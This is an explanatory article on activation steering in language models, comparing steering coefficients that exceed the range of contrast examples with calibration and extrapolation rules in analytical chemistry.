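# Extrapolating steering coefficients beyond the range of the contrast examples

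## Steering a language model with contrast examples

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. The user adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. A multiplier, the steering coefficient (α), scales the vector before it is added. The vector usually comes from contrast examples, which are two sets of texts, one showing some behaviour (such as flattering the user or refusing a request) and one not showing it. The procedure doesn't limit the coefficient to the range of those examples, so a user can raise it until the model's internal numbers lie further out than they did for any example text. How far the coefficient can sensibly be raised is a question about extrapolation, which means using a relation outside the range of the data that established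 it.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the word "cat" might become token 1777 (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The model then replaces that number with a vector, which is a list of numbers set during training.

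Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received instead of overwriting it, so every token has a running sum across the layers, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the new token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

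An activation is the model's residual stream vector for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in 2023 and steering researchers have used heavily since, has 32 layers, and each of its activations consists of 4,096 numbers. We can picture an activation as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Two texts give two points, and subtracting one from the other gives the arrow between them.

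### From two sets of texts to one vector

One of Braun's examples is a question that tests for short-sightedness. The model can have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week; answer A is to wait, and answer B is to take the 10 dollars. Braun makes two texts from this question that differ only in the last letter. The positive example ends in B, the short-sighted choice, and the negative example ends in A. The model processes both, and Braun records the activation at the answer letter in layer 13. The last token is a good place to record because attention can by then have brought in information from the whole text. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives the same reason for using the last token.

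A single pair is a poor measure of the behaviour because its two answers differ in letter, A or B, as well as in short-sightedness. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that the letter alone always separates such activations into two clusters. Averaging over a few hundred questions, with the short-sighted answer sometimes under A and sometimes under B, should largely cancel the effect of the letter and leave that of the behaviour. Braun uses 250 pairs per vector.

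Write μ₊ for the mean activation of the positive examples and μ₋ for the mean activation of the negative ones. The steering vector is the difference of means:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

If the examples are paired, subtracting within each pair and averaging the differences gives the same vector v as subtracting one set's average from the other's. Pairing helps keep irrelevant differences between the texts small. Some researchers rescale their vectors to a standard length. Unless stated otherwise, v is not rescaled here, so a coefficient of 1 corresponds to the average difference between the two sets.

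Steering then replaces an activation h by a shifted one. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the operation is

h ← h + αv

and every layer above the chosen one computes its results from the shifted activation. A coefficient of 0 leaves the model alone, and a negative coefficient pushes away from the behaviour.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions μ₋ = (2, 1) and μ₊ = (5, 3), so v = (3, 2). Steering with α = 1 moves an activation at the negative mean to (5, 3), the positive mean. Steering with α = 3 moves it to (11, 7), which is past the positive mean by twice the distance between the two means.

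The user also has to choose a layer and a set of token positions. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat with coefficients of −1 and 1, and got the strongest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. They add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, including each token that the model generates. Other researchers add it only at the start of the prompt. Two interventions can therefore be quite different even if they use the same α, vector and model.

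### Where the method came from

Before 2023, researchers who wanted a steering vector mostly searched for one by gradient descent, which they had to repeat for each new vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another could be enough. To test this technique, called Activation Addition, the researchers ran "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2-XL, an older model whose activations have 1,600 numbers. They took the difference between the activations at a chosen layer, multiplied it by a coefficient and added it to the activations at the first positions of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

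The subtraction mattered. When Turner and colleagues added the activations for "Love" at a coefficient of 3 without subtracting those for "Hate", the insults came back. The size of the coefficient also mattered. At 100, a wedding vector produced sentence fragments with the word "wedding" scattered through them. The coefficients in their showcase examples run from 1 to 15, and they usually searched between 3 and 20. They chose the showcase from vectors that worked and report that they kept no complete statistics on the search, so these ranges show what they tried and liked more than what works best in general.

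Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds and called the method Contrastive Activation Addition. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or modify the system). On Llama 2 13B Chat, a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a coefficient of −1 lowered it to 0.45. A coefficient of 1 should also have raised the probability of the sycophantic answer, but the average fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. For free-form answers, they show examples at 2 and −2. They limited the range because the larger coefficients they tried reduced the quality of the text.

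The coefficients of 15 in the first paper and 2 in the second don't show that steering became more efficient, because they scale different vectors. The first vector is a difference between two prompts and the second is a mean over hundreds of pairs, so their lengths differ. The papers also use different models, layers and token positions. Later work has mostly kept the difference of means and changed how the examples are written. For the "persona vectors" of 2025, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues adopt for their own experiments, an automated pipeline produces the contrasting prompts.

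### The linear representation hypothesis

There is no obvious reason why any of this should work. Adding numbers to the intermediate results of most computer programs would simply break them. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put into the form that made it popular. Call any property of the input that a network represents a feature. Under the hypothesis, each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ in the space of activations, and an activation in which several features are present, with values x₁, x₂ and so on, is the sum

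x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

This formula implies both that features correspond to directions and that doubling a feature's value doubles the length of the vector it contributes. Chris Olah, a coauthor, later separated these two claims in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He proposed that a representation is linear in the mathematical sense if it obeys "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling", so that moving outward along a ray from zero gives the same feature at higher intensity. He offered this as a working definition and said he was not at all confident it would last.

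Intensity as scaling is what makes large coefficients look natural. Suppose that W is the direction for short-sightedness, and that an activation h consists of an amount x of it plus everything else, r:

h = xW + r

Suppose also that the positive examples have, on average, an amount Δ more of it than the negative ones, and that all other differences cancel. Then v = ΔW, and steering gives

h + αv = (x + αΔ)W + r

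A coefficient of 1 raises the intensity by the average gap between the contrast examples, and a coefficient of 5 raises it by five times that gap. The expression has no term for the range the examples cover. If greater length simply means greater intensity, the examples only have to supply the direction, and the user can make the coefficient as large as the task requires.

This argument is weakest for values of x that no text has produced. The formula of Elhage and colleagues describes activations that a network produces on its own from text, so it provides no evidence about how the later layers respond to other values.

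The linear representation hypothesis is also less settled than its popularity suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, and found that a substantial share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify tools such as steering vectors. The survey distinguishes a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle, for instance. The weak version is hard to refute, but for the same reason it is little help in predicting whether the next feature one wants to steer is linear. The best-known theoretical results apply only to a model's last layer, whereas steering usually works best in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs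 a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims.

For steering with large coefficients, doubts about magnitude matter more than doubts about direction. Braun expects that a feature's strength may saturate, so that beyond some point further movement changes little. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many features, such as a particular person or place, don't come in degrees the way loudness does. For these features, a long vector is better understood as strong evidence that the thing is present or relevant. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports features that encode a value, such as a coordinate, along a direction. Moving further along such a direction would give a different value rather than a more intense feature. In one experiment with small recurrent networks, magnitude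 distinguished one category from another.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a fixed vector built to favour correct answers on Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small model from Google. The vector favoured the correct answer on questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer more probability, but favoured the wrong answer where the wrong answer started ahead. On such multiple-choice questions, raising the coefficient could therefore strengthen whichever answer the model already favoured, regardless of the vector's label. The experiments cover only one model and two sets of questions, so the result may not apply to all steering, but it shows that researchers need to check whether a vector has the effect its label describes, as well as checking its length.

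### Why would anyone need more than 1?

By construction, a coefficient of 1 adds the whole average difference between texts that show the behaviour and texts that do not. An activation that begins at the negative mean ends at the positive mean. If the model behaved as it does on the positive examples whenever its activations lay where theirs lie, 1 would be enough for a typical text, and less would do for a text that already showed some of the behaviour. (*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises the method on just this point: it adds the same αv however much of the behaviour is already there, so the coefficient alone does not fix the outcome.)

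Published coefficients often exceed 1, and Turner and colleagues used values as high as 15. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that the target behaviour increased until the coefficient reached about 2 on one Llama model and about 6 on a larger one. Every group that raised the coefficient far enough ended up with damaged text.

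The claim that steering often works best beyond the contrast examples needs testing, because a coefficient above 1 does not necessarily move an activation beyond them. Some positive examples lie well beyond their mean, and the activation being steered may start short of the negative mean, in which case even a coefficient of 2 might leave it among the examples. One therefore has to know both the contrast range, which is the stretch along the steering direction that the contrast examples' activations occupy, and the tested range, which is the set of coefficients at which someone has measured the steered model's behaviour. A user whose coefficient falls outside the contrast range but inside the tested range is extrapolating from the examples but has direct evidence of what the model does.

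## Calibration curves and what chemists allow outside their range

Analytical chemists face the same problem whenever a sample contains more of a substance than any of the samples they used to set up their instrument. An instrument that measures a drug in blood produces a signal, such as a current or a count of ions, and calibration is the procedure that lets the chemist work out what amount of the drug would produce that signal. Regulators and standards bodies have written detailed rules for calibration, including rules for samples above the calibrated range.

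### From standards to a reading

The chemist starts with calibration standards, which are samples of known content. For a drug in blood plasma, the chemist takes plasma without the drug and adds measured amounts of it, which chemists call spiking. The instrument gives a signal for each standard. The chemist then plots signal against content and fits a line,

y = a + bx

where x is the content, y the signal, a the intercept and b the slope. An unknown sample gives a signal y₀, and solving the equation for x gives its content:

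x₀ = (y₀ − a)/b

Hibbert, Korte and Örnemark (2021), in *Metrological and quality concepts in analytical chemistry*, call the fitted relation between content and signal the calibration function. Chemists often call its inverse, which turns a signal into a content, the analytical function. For example, if the fitted relation is signal = a + b × content, with a = 1 and b = 2, a signal of 9 corresponds to a content of 4.

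An instrument's response follows a straight line only over a limited range of concentrations, called the linear range. At very low concentrations the signal disappears into the background, and at high concentrations the detector, or the chemistry behind it, saturates. Hibbert and colleagues define the limits of quantification as the smallest and largest values that a procedure can measure well enough for its purpose.

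*Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), the main rulebook for measuring drugs in blood and tissue, places these limits at the lowest and highest standards. It comes from ICH, the council through which drug regulators agree on common technical requirements. For chromatographic methods, which separate a sample into its components before measuring them, the rulebook calls for standards at six or more concentrations. At least three quarters of these must measure within 15% of their true concentration, or 20% for the lowest. If the highest standard fails, the upper limit drops to the next standard down, and the laboratory has to reanalyse any samples that now lie outside the range.

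The matrix, which is everything in a sample other than the substance of interest, can also distort the signal. An additive matrix effect shifts the whole calibration line up or down, and a multiplicative one changes its slope. Either way, a line fitted to standards in pure water may give wrong results for blood. For example, when chemists measure arsenic by counting ions by their mass, chloride in the sample can combine with argon to form an ion that only a high-resolution instrument can distinguish from arsenic. ICH therefore asks laboratories to prepare their standards in the same kind of matrix as the samples, and to check chromatographic methods on matrix from at least six different sources.

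### How precise is a reading?

If a laboratory repeats a calibration, it gets a slightly different line, and a second measurement of the same sample gives a slightly different signal. The textbook approximation for the resulting standard error of x₀ is

SE(x₀) = (s/b)·√(1/m + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The factor s is the typical scatter of the standards' signals around the fitted line. Dividing it by the slope b converts it from units of signal to units of content, so a steeper line gives more precise readings.

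Under the root, m is the number of times the chemist measures the unknown sample, and 1/m shrinks as repeated measurements average out the noise in y₀. The number of standards is n, and 1/n represents the uncertainty in the overall height of the line. The last term represents the uncertainty in its slope, where x̄ is the mean content of the standards and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that mean. An error in the slope tilts the line around its centre, so it affects readings more the further they are from x̄. Standards that are more widely spread have a larger Sxx, which reduces this term because the slope is known more precisely.

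The formula gives an answer for any x₀, however far above the highest standard. The interval widens smoothly with distance, and nothing changes where the standards end.

### A good fit with a wrong answer

Suppose that a chemist prepares standards at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and that the instrument's true response is

y = x/(1 + x/100)

This response starts out almost proportional to content and slowly flattens. Suppose also that there is no random noise at all. Least squares then gives the line y = 0.117 + 0.909x, with these differences between the signals and the line:

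| Content | Signal | Signal minus line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.117 |
| 2 | 1.961 | +0.026 |
| 4 | 3.846 | +0.094 |
| 6 | 5.660 | +0.091 |
| 8 | 7.407 | +0.020 |
| 10 | 9.091 | −0.114 |

The line accounts for 99.92% of the variation in the signal (R² = 0.9992). For every standard above zero, the content calculated from the line is within 3% of the true content.

Now take a sample with a true content of 20. Its signal is 20/1.2 = 16.67, and the line converts this to (16.67 − 0.117)/0.909, or about 18.2. To find the standard error, the chemist uses s = 0.106, m = 1, n = 6, x̄ = 5 and Sxx = 70:

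SE(x₀) = (0.106/0.909)·√(1 + 1/6 + 13.2²/70) ≈ 0.223

With six standards and two fitted parameters, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side of the estimate. It runs from 17.6 to 18.8, and the true value is far outside it.

The interval misses because the formula assumes a straight line. It accounts for random scatter and the resulting uncertainty in a and b, but not for curvature in the true response. In this example s comes entirely from curvature, which the formula treats as noise. With many more standards between 0 and 10 and many repeated measurements of the sample, the interval would shrink toward a single wrong value near 18.2, making the chemist more confident in it.

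An error of 9% might be acceptable, and it is within the 15% tolerance that ICH applies to standards. But the standards don't show how fast the error grows. A sample with a true content of 100 would read as about 55, with an interval from 53 to 57.

The chemist could have noticed the curvature by plotting the differences between the signals and the line. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2002) recommend this plot in *Harmonized guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis*, because a curved pattern suggests that the line is the wrong model. The last column of the table shows such a pattern, negative at both ends and positive in the middle. R² would not have revealed the curvature, and they call the correlation coefficient, whose square is R², misleading as a test of linearity and advise against using it.

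*Water quality* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, gives another test of linearity. The chemist calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring calibration standards. If the response is linear, these slopes scatter around a constant value. Here they fall steadily: 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.87, 0.84.

Both tests work well here because the example has no noise. A random error of 0.1 in each signal would give each of those slopes an error of about 0.07, half the total fall, and the chemist could easily miss the trend. Curvature too slight to detect among the standards can still cause a large error beyond them.

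### What the rules allow above the highest standard

For this reason, ISO treats a calibration function as valid only for the working range that the calibration standards cover, however well the curve fits. Thompson and colleagues conclude that there is no generally safe way to extrapolate from accuracy tests made at one or two concentrations, because too much depends on the individual system. They do allow an analyst to use judgement and treat a range around the tested concentration as validated, if the report states how wide that range is. They also recommend that calibration standards extend to 150% of the expected concentration, so that ordinary samples lie well inside the range.

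If a sample still reads above the highest standard, chemists usually dilute it. In the worked example, diluting the sample fourfold lowers its content from 20 to 5. The diluted sample reads as 5.11, and multiplying by four gives 20.4, which is much closer to the true value than 18.2.

*Establishing and Verifying an Extended Measuring Interval Through Specimen Dilution and Spiking* (Budd, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, explains how to extend the measuring interval of a medical test. The extended interval reaches up to the ordinary upper limit multiplied by the dilution factor, so with a limit of 10 and a fourfold dilution, the laboratory can report results up to 40. This isn't an extrapolation of the calibration line, because the instrument measures only the diluted sample, which lies within its range. If the diluted sample reads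 5, the laboratory multiplies by four and reports 20. That multiplication depends on how accurately the chemist mixed two volumes, not on the instrument's response.

Dilution can also introduce errors, for example by changing the matrix. ICH asks laboratories to prepare samples above the upper limit, dilute them and show that the corrected results are accurate, with at least five repeats for each dilution factor in chromatographic methods. Any dilution factor the laboratory uses later must fall within the range it tested.

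If many samples lie above the limit, ICH prefers that the laboratory change the calibration range where it can and revalidate the method as far as the change requires. For binding tests, such as those that use antibodies, ICH also permits "anchor points", which are extra standards beyond the limits that help determine the shape of the fitted curve. They don't extend the range in which the laboratory can report results.

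### Standard addition

One common method, standard addition, does extrapolate. The chemist divides the sample into equal portions and adds known amounts of the substance being measured to all but one. Suppose the portion with nothing added gives a signal of 6, a portion with 2 units added gives 9, and a portion with 4 units added gives 12. The line through these points has a slope of 1.5 and, extended to the left, reaches zero signal at −4, so each portion originally contained 4 units. Every portion measured contained at least that much, so the chemist has followed the line outside the data.

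Chemists accept this because every portion contains the sample's own matrix. If something in the blood halves the signal from the drug already there, it also halves the signal from the added drug, so the estimated concentration stays the same. Hibbert and colleagues therefore describe the result as unbiased when the matrix effect is multiplicative.

ICH restricts the method to instruments with a linear response. The method also fails if the matrix effect is additive. If another substance adds 1.5 to every signal in the example, the line crosses zero at −5, and the chemist reports 5 units instead of 4. The extrapolation therefore relies on outside knowledge that the response is linear all the way down and that a sample without the drug would give no signal.

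### One signal, two concentrations

In the worked example the response flattened but kept rising, whereas some responses rise and then fall. An immunoassay measures a substance using antibodies, proteins that bind to it. In the common "sandwich" design, one antibody is fixed to a surface and captures a molecule of the substance, and a second, labeled antibody attaches to the same molecule. Washing removes the unattached labels, and the rest produce the signal. At ordinary concentrations, more of the substance means more sandwiches and a stronger signal.

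The high-dose hook effect occurs when the analyst adds everything at once and the concentration is very high. The fixed antibodies hold molecules that have no label, while the labelled antibodies attach to other molecules floating in the liquid. Few complete sandwiches form, so most of the label washes away and the signal falls.

A simple formula with this shape is 4x/(1 + x)², which peaks at x = 1. Concentrations of 0.25 and 4 both give a signal of 0.64, so an analyst who assumes that a sample at 4 lies on the rising side will report a sixteenth of the true amount. In the worked example, the high reading at least showed that the sample lay above the standards. This error is worse because the hook effect makes the signal look like that of an ordinary sample well inside the range.

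Dilution distinguishes the two cases. A fourfold dilution takes the concentrated sample from 4 to 1 and raises its signal from 0.64 to 1, but it takes the weak sample from 0.25 to about 0.06 and lowers its signal to 0.22. ICH recommends a similar check. The laboratory prepares a sample above the upper limit, measures it undiluted to look for a reduced signal, and then at three or more dilutions.

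### Two means are not a calibration

If we treat the two sets of contrast examples as calibration standards, with the negative mean μ₋ at 0 on the coefficient scale and the positive mean μ₊ at 1, we have only two points, which can't show whether a response bends. If the chemist in the worked example had used only the standards at 0 and 10, the line would have passed exactly through both. R² would have been 1, there would have been no differences to plot, and a true 20 would have read as 18.3. The chemist also couldn't have calculated s, because fitting the line's two parameters uses up both points.

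Laboratories use one- or two-point calibrations only after someone has established linearity with more points. ISO makes this a separate first step and asks for at least five different analyte contents. ICH similarly requires laboratories that measure drugs with commercial test kits to establish the curve themselves, with enough standards, if the kit comes with a one- or two-point curve. In steering, users often skip this step and assume linearity based on the linear representation hypothesis.

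The individual examples don't provide calibration points between the two means. Their activations spread out along the steering direction, but the examples usually have only two labels, such as sycophantic or not, with no record of how sycophantic each text is. The examples may also come from a different context than the text the user wants to steer, which a chemist would call a difference in matrix. Computing a vector at the answer letters of multiple-choice questions and then using it in open conversation is like calibrating an instrument with water samples and then using it to test blood.

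### Observing and interfering

Contrast examples also differ from standards in how the data are collected. A chemist puts a known amount of the substance into each standard, so the calibration records the result of that action. A researcher who collects contrast examples only records activations, without changing any to see what happens.

A relation in passively collected data need not predict the result of an intervention, as the statistician George Box explained in *Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966). Suppose an impurity in a chemical reactor causes foam and also lowers the yield, and the operators raise the pressure whenever they see foam. The plant's records will show low yields at high pressure. As long as the operators keep to this habit, an engineer can use the pressure to predict the yield. But lowering the pressure won't improve the yield, because the impurity will still be there.

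Thirty years later, Box (1996) returned to the point in *Quality Quandaries*, warning that a fitted model can be useful for prediction but "totally misleading" about causes. In a collection of his remarks at the University of St Andrews, he says that to find out what happens when you interfere with a system, "you have to interfere with it (not just passively observe it)".

Like the pressure, a direction in activation space might separate sycophantic texts from others because it correlates with sycophancy, without the later layers using it to produce sycophancy. This applies to small coefficients as well as large ones. In the sycophancy test by Panickssery and colleagues, even a coefficient of 1 slightly reduced sycophancy when it should have increased it, so staying close to the examples doesn't guarantee the intended effect.

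### The sweep as the real calibration

A coefficient sweep is the steering equivalent of calibration. The researcher steers the model at several coefficients and measures the behaviour at each one. The coefficients correspond to the standards, since the researcher sets each one exactly, and the response curve corresponds to the calibration curve. A sweep meets Box's requirement because every point on the curve comes from an intervention. It most resembles standard addition, in which the chemist adds known amounts to the actual sample. Similarly, the researcher adds known multiples of v to the activations of the actual model, ideally on the kind of prompts it will later receive.

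Suppose a coefficient of 2 moves a typical activation to the edge of the contrast range, and a researcher has measured the behaviour at each whole number from 0 to 6. A coefficient of 4 is then outside the contrast range but inside the tested range. A coefficient of 8 is outside both, and a user who predicts its effect from the curve is extrapolating in a way that ISO rules out for chemists.

Staying inside the tested range doesn't guarantee a reliable result. ISO requires laboratories to recheck a calibration function in each series of measurements, because it depends on the operating conditions. For steering, these conditions include the model, the layer, the token positions and the prompts. A sweep also gives evidence only about what the researcher scored, so a curve for sycophancy doesn't show whether the text remained fluent. The contrast range still matters after a sweep, because activations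 beyond it may be unlike any that the model produces without steering. Judging this properly requires measuring distances in many dimensions, not just position along one line.

The chemists' remedy of adding higher standards has two counterparts in steering. A researcher can test larger coefficients, which extends the tested range, or write examples that show the behaviour more strongly, which may extend the contrast range. Dilution has no useful counterpart. A chemist can dilute a sample fourfold and multiply the measured concentration by four because dilution changes the concentration by a known factor, however the instrument responds. Dividing a steering coefficient by four brings the activation back towards the examples, but the user wanted the strong effect, and multiplying the weak effect by four assumes the linear relationship that is in question.

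Chemists and steering users also work in opposite directions. A chemist infers an unknown content from a signal, while a steering user sets a coefficient, which has no agreed unit, and wants to know what behaviour will follow. A response that rises and then falls is therefore less of a problem for the steering user, who knows which side of the peak the chosen coefficient is on. It becomes ambiguous if the user works backwards from a target score, because a small coefficient and a much larger one may both produce that score.

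Someone working forwards also has less reason to extrapolate. In standard addition, the chemist extends the line down to zero because it is often impractical to remove the drug from the patient's blood and measure what is left. A user can find out what a coefficient of 8 does by running the model at 8 and examining the output, although this doesn't show how the model will respond to prompts unlike the ones tested.

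## Placing the contrast examples on the coefficient scale

To tell whether a coefficient moves an activation outside the range of the contrast examples, the user has to place the activation and the examples on the coefficient's scale.

### A position for every activation

The position of an activation h along the steering direction is

t(h) = (h − μ₋)·v / ‖v‖²

The vector h − μ₋ runs from the negative mean to the activation. Its dot product with v depends only on the part of that vector along v, and dividing by the squared length of v makes the gap between the two means the unit of distance. The negative mean therefore has position 0 and the positive mean has position 1. In the earlier example with μ₋ = (2, 1) and v = (3, 2), the activation (6, 0) differs from the negative mean by (4, −1), so its position is (12 − 2)/13, or about 0.77.

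Steering adds αv to the activation, which gives

t(h + αv) = t(h) + α(v·v)/‖v‖² = t(h) + α

Every activation moves by α, whatever its starting position. Braun uses the same line but puts zero halfway between the means, with the negative mean at κ = −1 and the positive mean at κ = 1, so t = (κ + 1)/2. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses Braun's version.

### A neutral prompt

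Suppose we project all activations onto the steering direction, in the model's own units, and the mean projection is 2 for the negative examples and 10 for the positive examples. The standard deviation within each class is 2. A neutral prompt, which shows neither the behaviour nor its opposite, has a projection of 6. The gap between the means is 8, so on the coefficient scale the neutral prompt is at (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5 and one standard deviation is 2/8 = 0.25.

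A coefficient of 0.5 adds 4 and takes this prompt to the positive mean. A coefficient of 1 takes it to 14, two standard deviations past the positive mean, and a coefficient of 3 takes it to 30, ten standard deviations past.

If both classes have the same spread, the number of standard deviations past the positive mean is

z = (t + α − 1)·d′

where t is the starting position and d′ is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation, here 8/2 = 4. Braun calls d′ the discriminability index and found, across 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, that steering was stronger and more reliable for behaviours with a higher d′.

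The highest d′ that Hundia and colleagues found at any layer was between 2.0 and 2.5 for sycophancy, depending on the model, and between 7.6 and 10 for short-sightedness. Starting from the midpoint, a coefficient of 1 would therefore land about one standard deviation past the positive mean for sycophancy, but four or five past it for short-sightedness. Steering tends to leave the contrast range at the smallest coefficients for the behaviours that are easiest to steer, so leaving the range is not in itself a sign of a bad vector.

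### Starting points vary

Real prompts don't all start at 0.5. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built an honesty vector for Llama 3.3 70B. Ordinary prompts from general tests of knowledge and instruction-following projected around or below the boundary between the honest and dishonest examples, even though the prompts weren't dishonest.

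The starting point can also move during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations along a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other personas. The activations stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position.

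Steering itself may add to the movement. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), as the generated text went on, its activations aligned more closely with the vector that had steered it. The paper used cosine similarity, which compares directions and not positions, but the result suggests that later tokens may start further along the line because the model has already read its own steered text. A constant coefficient would then leave them further out than the first tokens.

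Setting an activation's position along v directly, instead of adding to it, removes the dependence on where the activation started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* does this by removing each activation's component along v and then placing every activation at a chosen position t. On Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts then produced nearly the same refusal rates at positions of −0.5 and 1.5, but the rates differed more at 0 and 1. Since every activation had the same position and 1, the positive mean, still wasn't quite enough, differences in starting point can't be the only reason for going past it.

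### Where does the contrast range end?

The contrast range has no natural endpoint, and the one chosen affects how many coefficients count as extrapolation. The table shows three possible endpoints for the example above, assuming the positive examples follow a bell curve.

| Endpoint | Projection | Position | Largest α from the neutral prompt | Largest α from the negative mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
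| Positive mean | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 95th percentile of positive examples | 13.3 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| Most extreme of 250 positive examples | about 15.6 | about 1.7 | about 1.2 | about 1.7 |

The positive mean is the most cautious limit. Steering to it places the activation where a typical positive example lies along this line. But about half of the positive examples lie further out, so it makes little sense to call everything past the mean extrapolation.

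The most extreme example fits the literal definition, because no example lies beyond it. However, it depends on a single text, which may be mislabelled or otherwise odd, and it moves outwards as the researcher collects more examples. We'd expect it at about 1.56 with 50 positive examples and about 1.81 with 1,000, even though the model and the behaviour are unchanged. It also hasn't been tested for accuracy, as a chemist's highest standard has.

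The 95th percentile is the best working endpoint because one positive example in twenty still lies beyond it, so the examples cover that region, though thinly. Its estimate also becomes more stable as the number of examples grows, but it needs a reasonable sample, since only two or three of 50 examples would lie past it. The 95% figure is a convention. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, chose it by analogy with the 5% significance level in statistics, although they apply it to distance from the positive examples in several directions at once. Reporting the most extreme example as well would show readers whether a coefficient reaches the thin edge of the data or goes past all of it.

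None of these endpoints shows where the model's behaviour will change. *The Assistant Axis* chose its limit by experiment. It tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 912,000 recorded projections as the minimum allowed projection during steering. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers against preserving the model's abilities. A percentile chosen without such tests only describes the examples.

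### The scale needs fresh examples

The formula puts the two means at 0 and 1 even if v is mostly noise. Suppose that the true means are 8 apart and that the variance within each class, summed over all 4,096 directions, is S = 1,000. If a researcher draws n texts independently for each class, the squared length of the vector will on average be

8² + 2S/n

With 250 texts per class, this comes to 72, close to the true 64. With 10 texts per class, it comes to 264, so the vector is about twice as long as it should be, and most of it points in irrelevant directions. The means of new positive and negative texts would then be only about 64/264 = 0.24 apart on the scale, instead of 1. Well-matched pairs reduce the noise but don't eliminate it.

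*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports results consistent with this. The raw gap between positive and negative activations shrank as the number of examples grew. Vectors from small sets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger sets kept improving at higher ones. A researcher can avoid being misled by computing v from one set of examples and measuring the positions, spread and endpoint on another.

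### Tokens and layers

A contrast range applies only to the layer and the method of collecting activations used to measure it. Hundia and colleagues compared three such methods in free text. Across layers and models, d′ reached at most 4.0 when they used the last token of each response and 6.9 when they averaged over all the response tokens. When they used the last token of the prompt, each model's highest d′ was between 15.6 and 29.3.

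For the prompt-only vectors, every positive example of a behaviour began with the same instruction to show it, and every negative example began with the same instruction to show the opposite. This probably explains the very high values, because the activations form two tight clusters around the two instructions. With a d′ of 29.3, a coefficient of 1 from the midpoint lands almost 15 standard deviations past the positive mean. But the standard deviation reflects differences between the questions, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the behaviour can vary.

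Averaging over a response also narrows the range, because token-to-token variation partly cancels. If the variation were independent, an average over 100 tokens would have a tenth of the spread of single tokens. But steering acts on single tokens, so Herbster and colleagues, who compute their vectors from response averages, also plotted individual tokens. The two classes remained separate. A user who sets the endpoint from averages alone will place it too close to the mean and count many ordinary tokens as outside the range.

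Each layer has its own means and its own v, so the placement of the contrast examples differs between layers. Hundia and colleagues found that the layers with the highest d′ were usually good layers to steer. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the top three of 22 layers by d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best possible improvement. In a layer with a high d′, the examples are tightly packed relative to the gap between the means, which makes the contrast range short in units of α. Steering moves t by α only at the layer where the user adds the vector. Later layers transform the result nonlinearly, so the user has to measure the position there again.

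### Collecting at the answer, steering everywhere

If the activations come from answer letters but the user steers free text, the examples' positions on the coefficient scale are measured on a different kind of token from the ones the vector acts on. For this reason, Vogels and colleagues collect activations at the last token of the prompt instead of at answer tokens.

The vector itself may also depend on the prompts used to make it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, some with the answer filled in and some without. The cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.07, a coefficient of 1 on the first moves an activation only as far along the second as a coefficient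 of 0.07 on the second would. An endpoint measured for one vector then can't be used for the other, even though both are for the same behaviour. All seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that steered about equally well on average, so a difference in direction doesn't show which vector is wrong.

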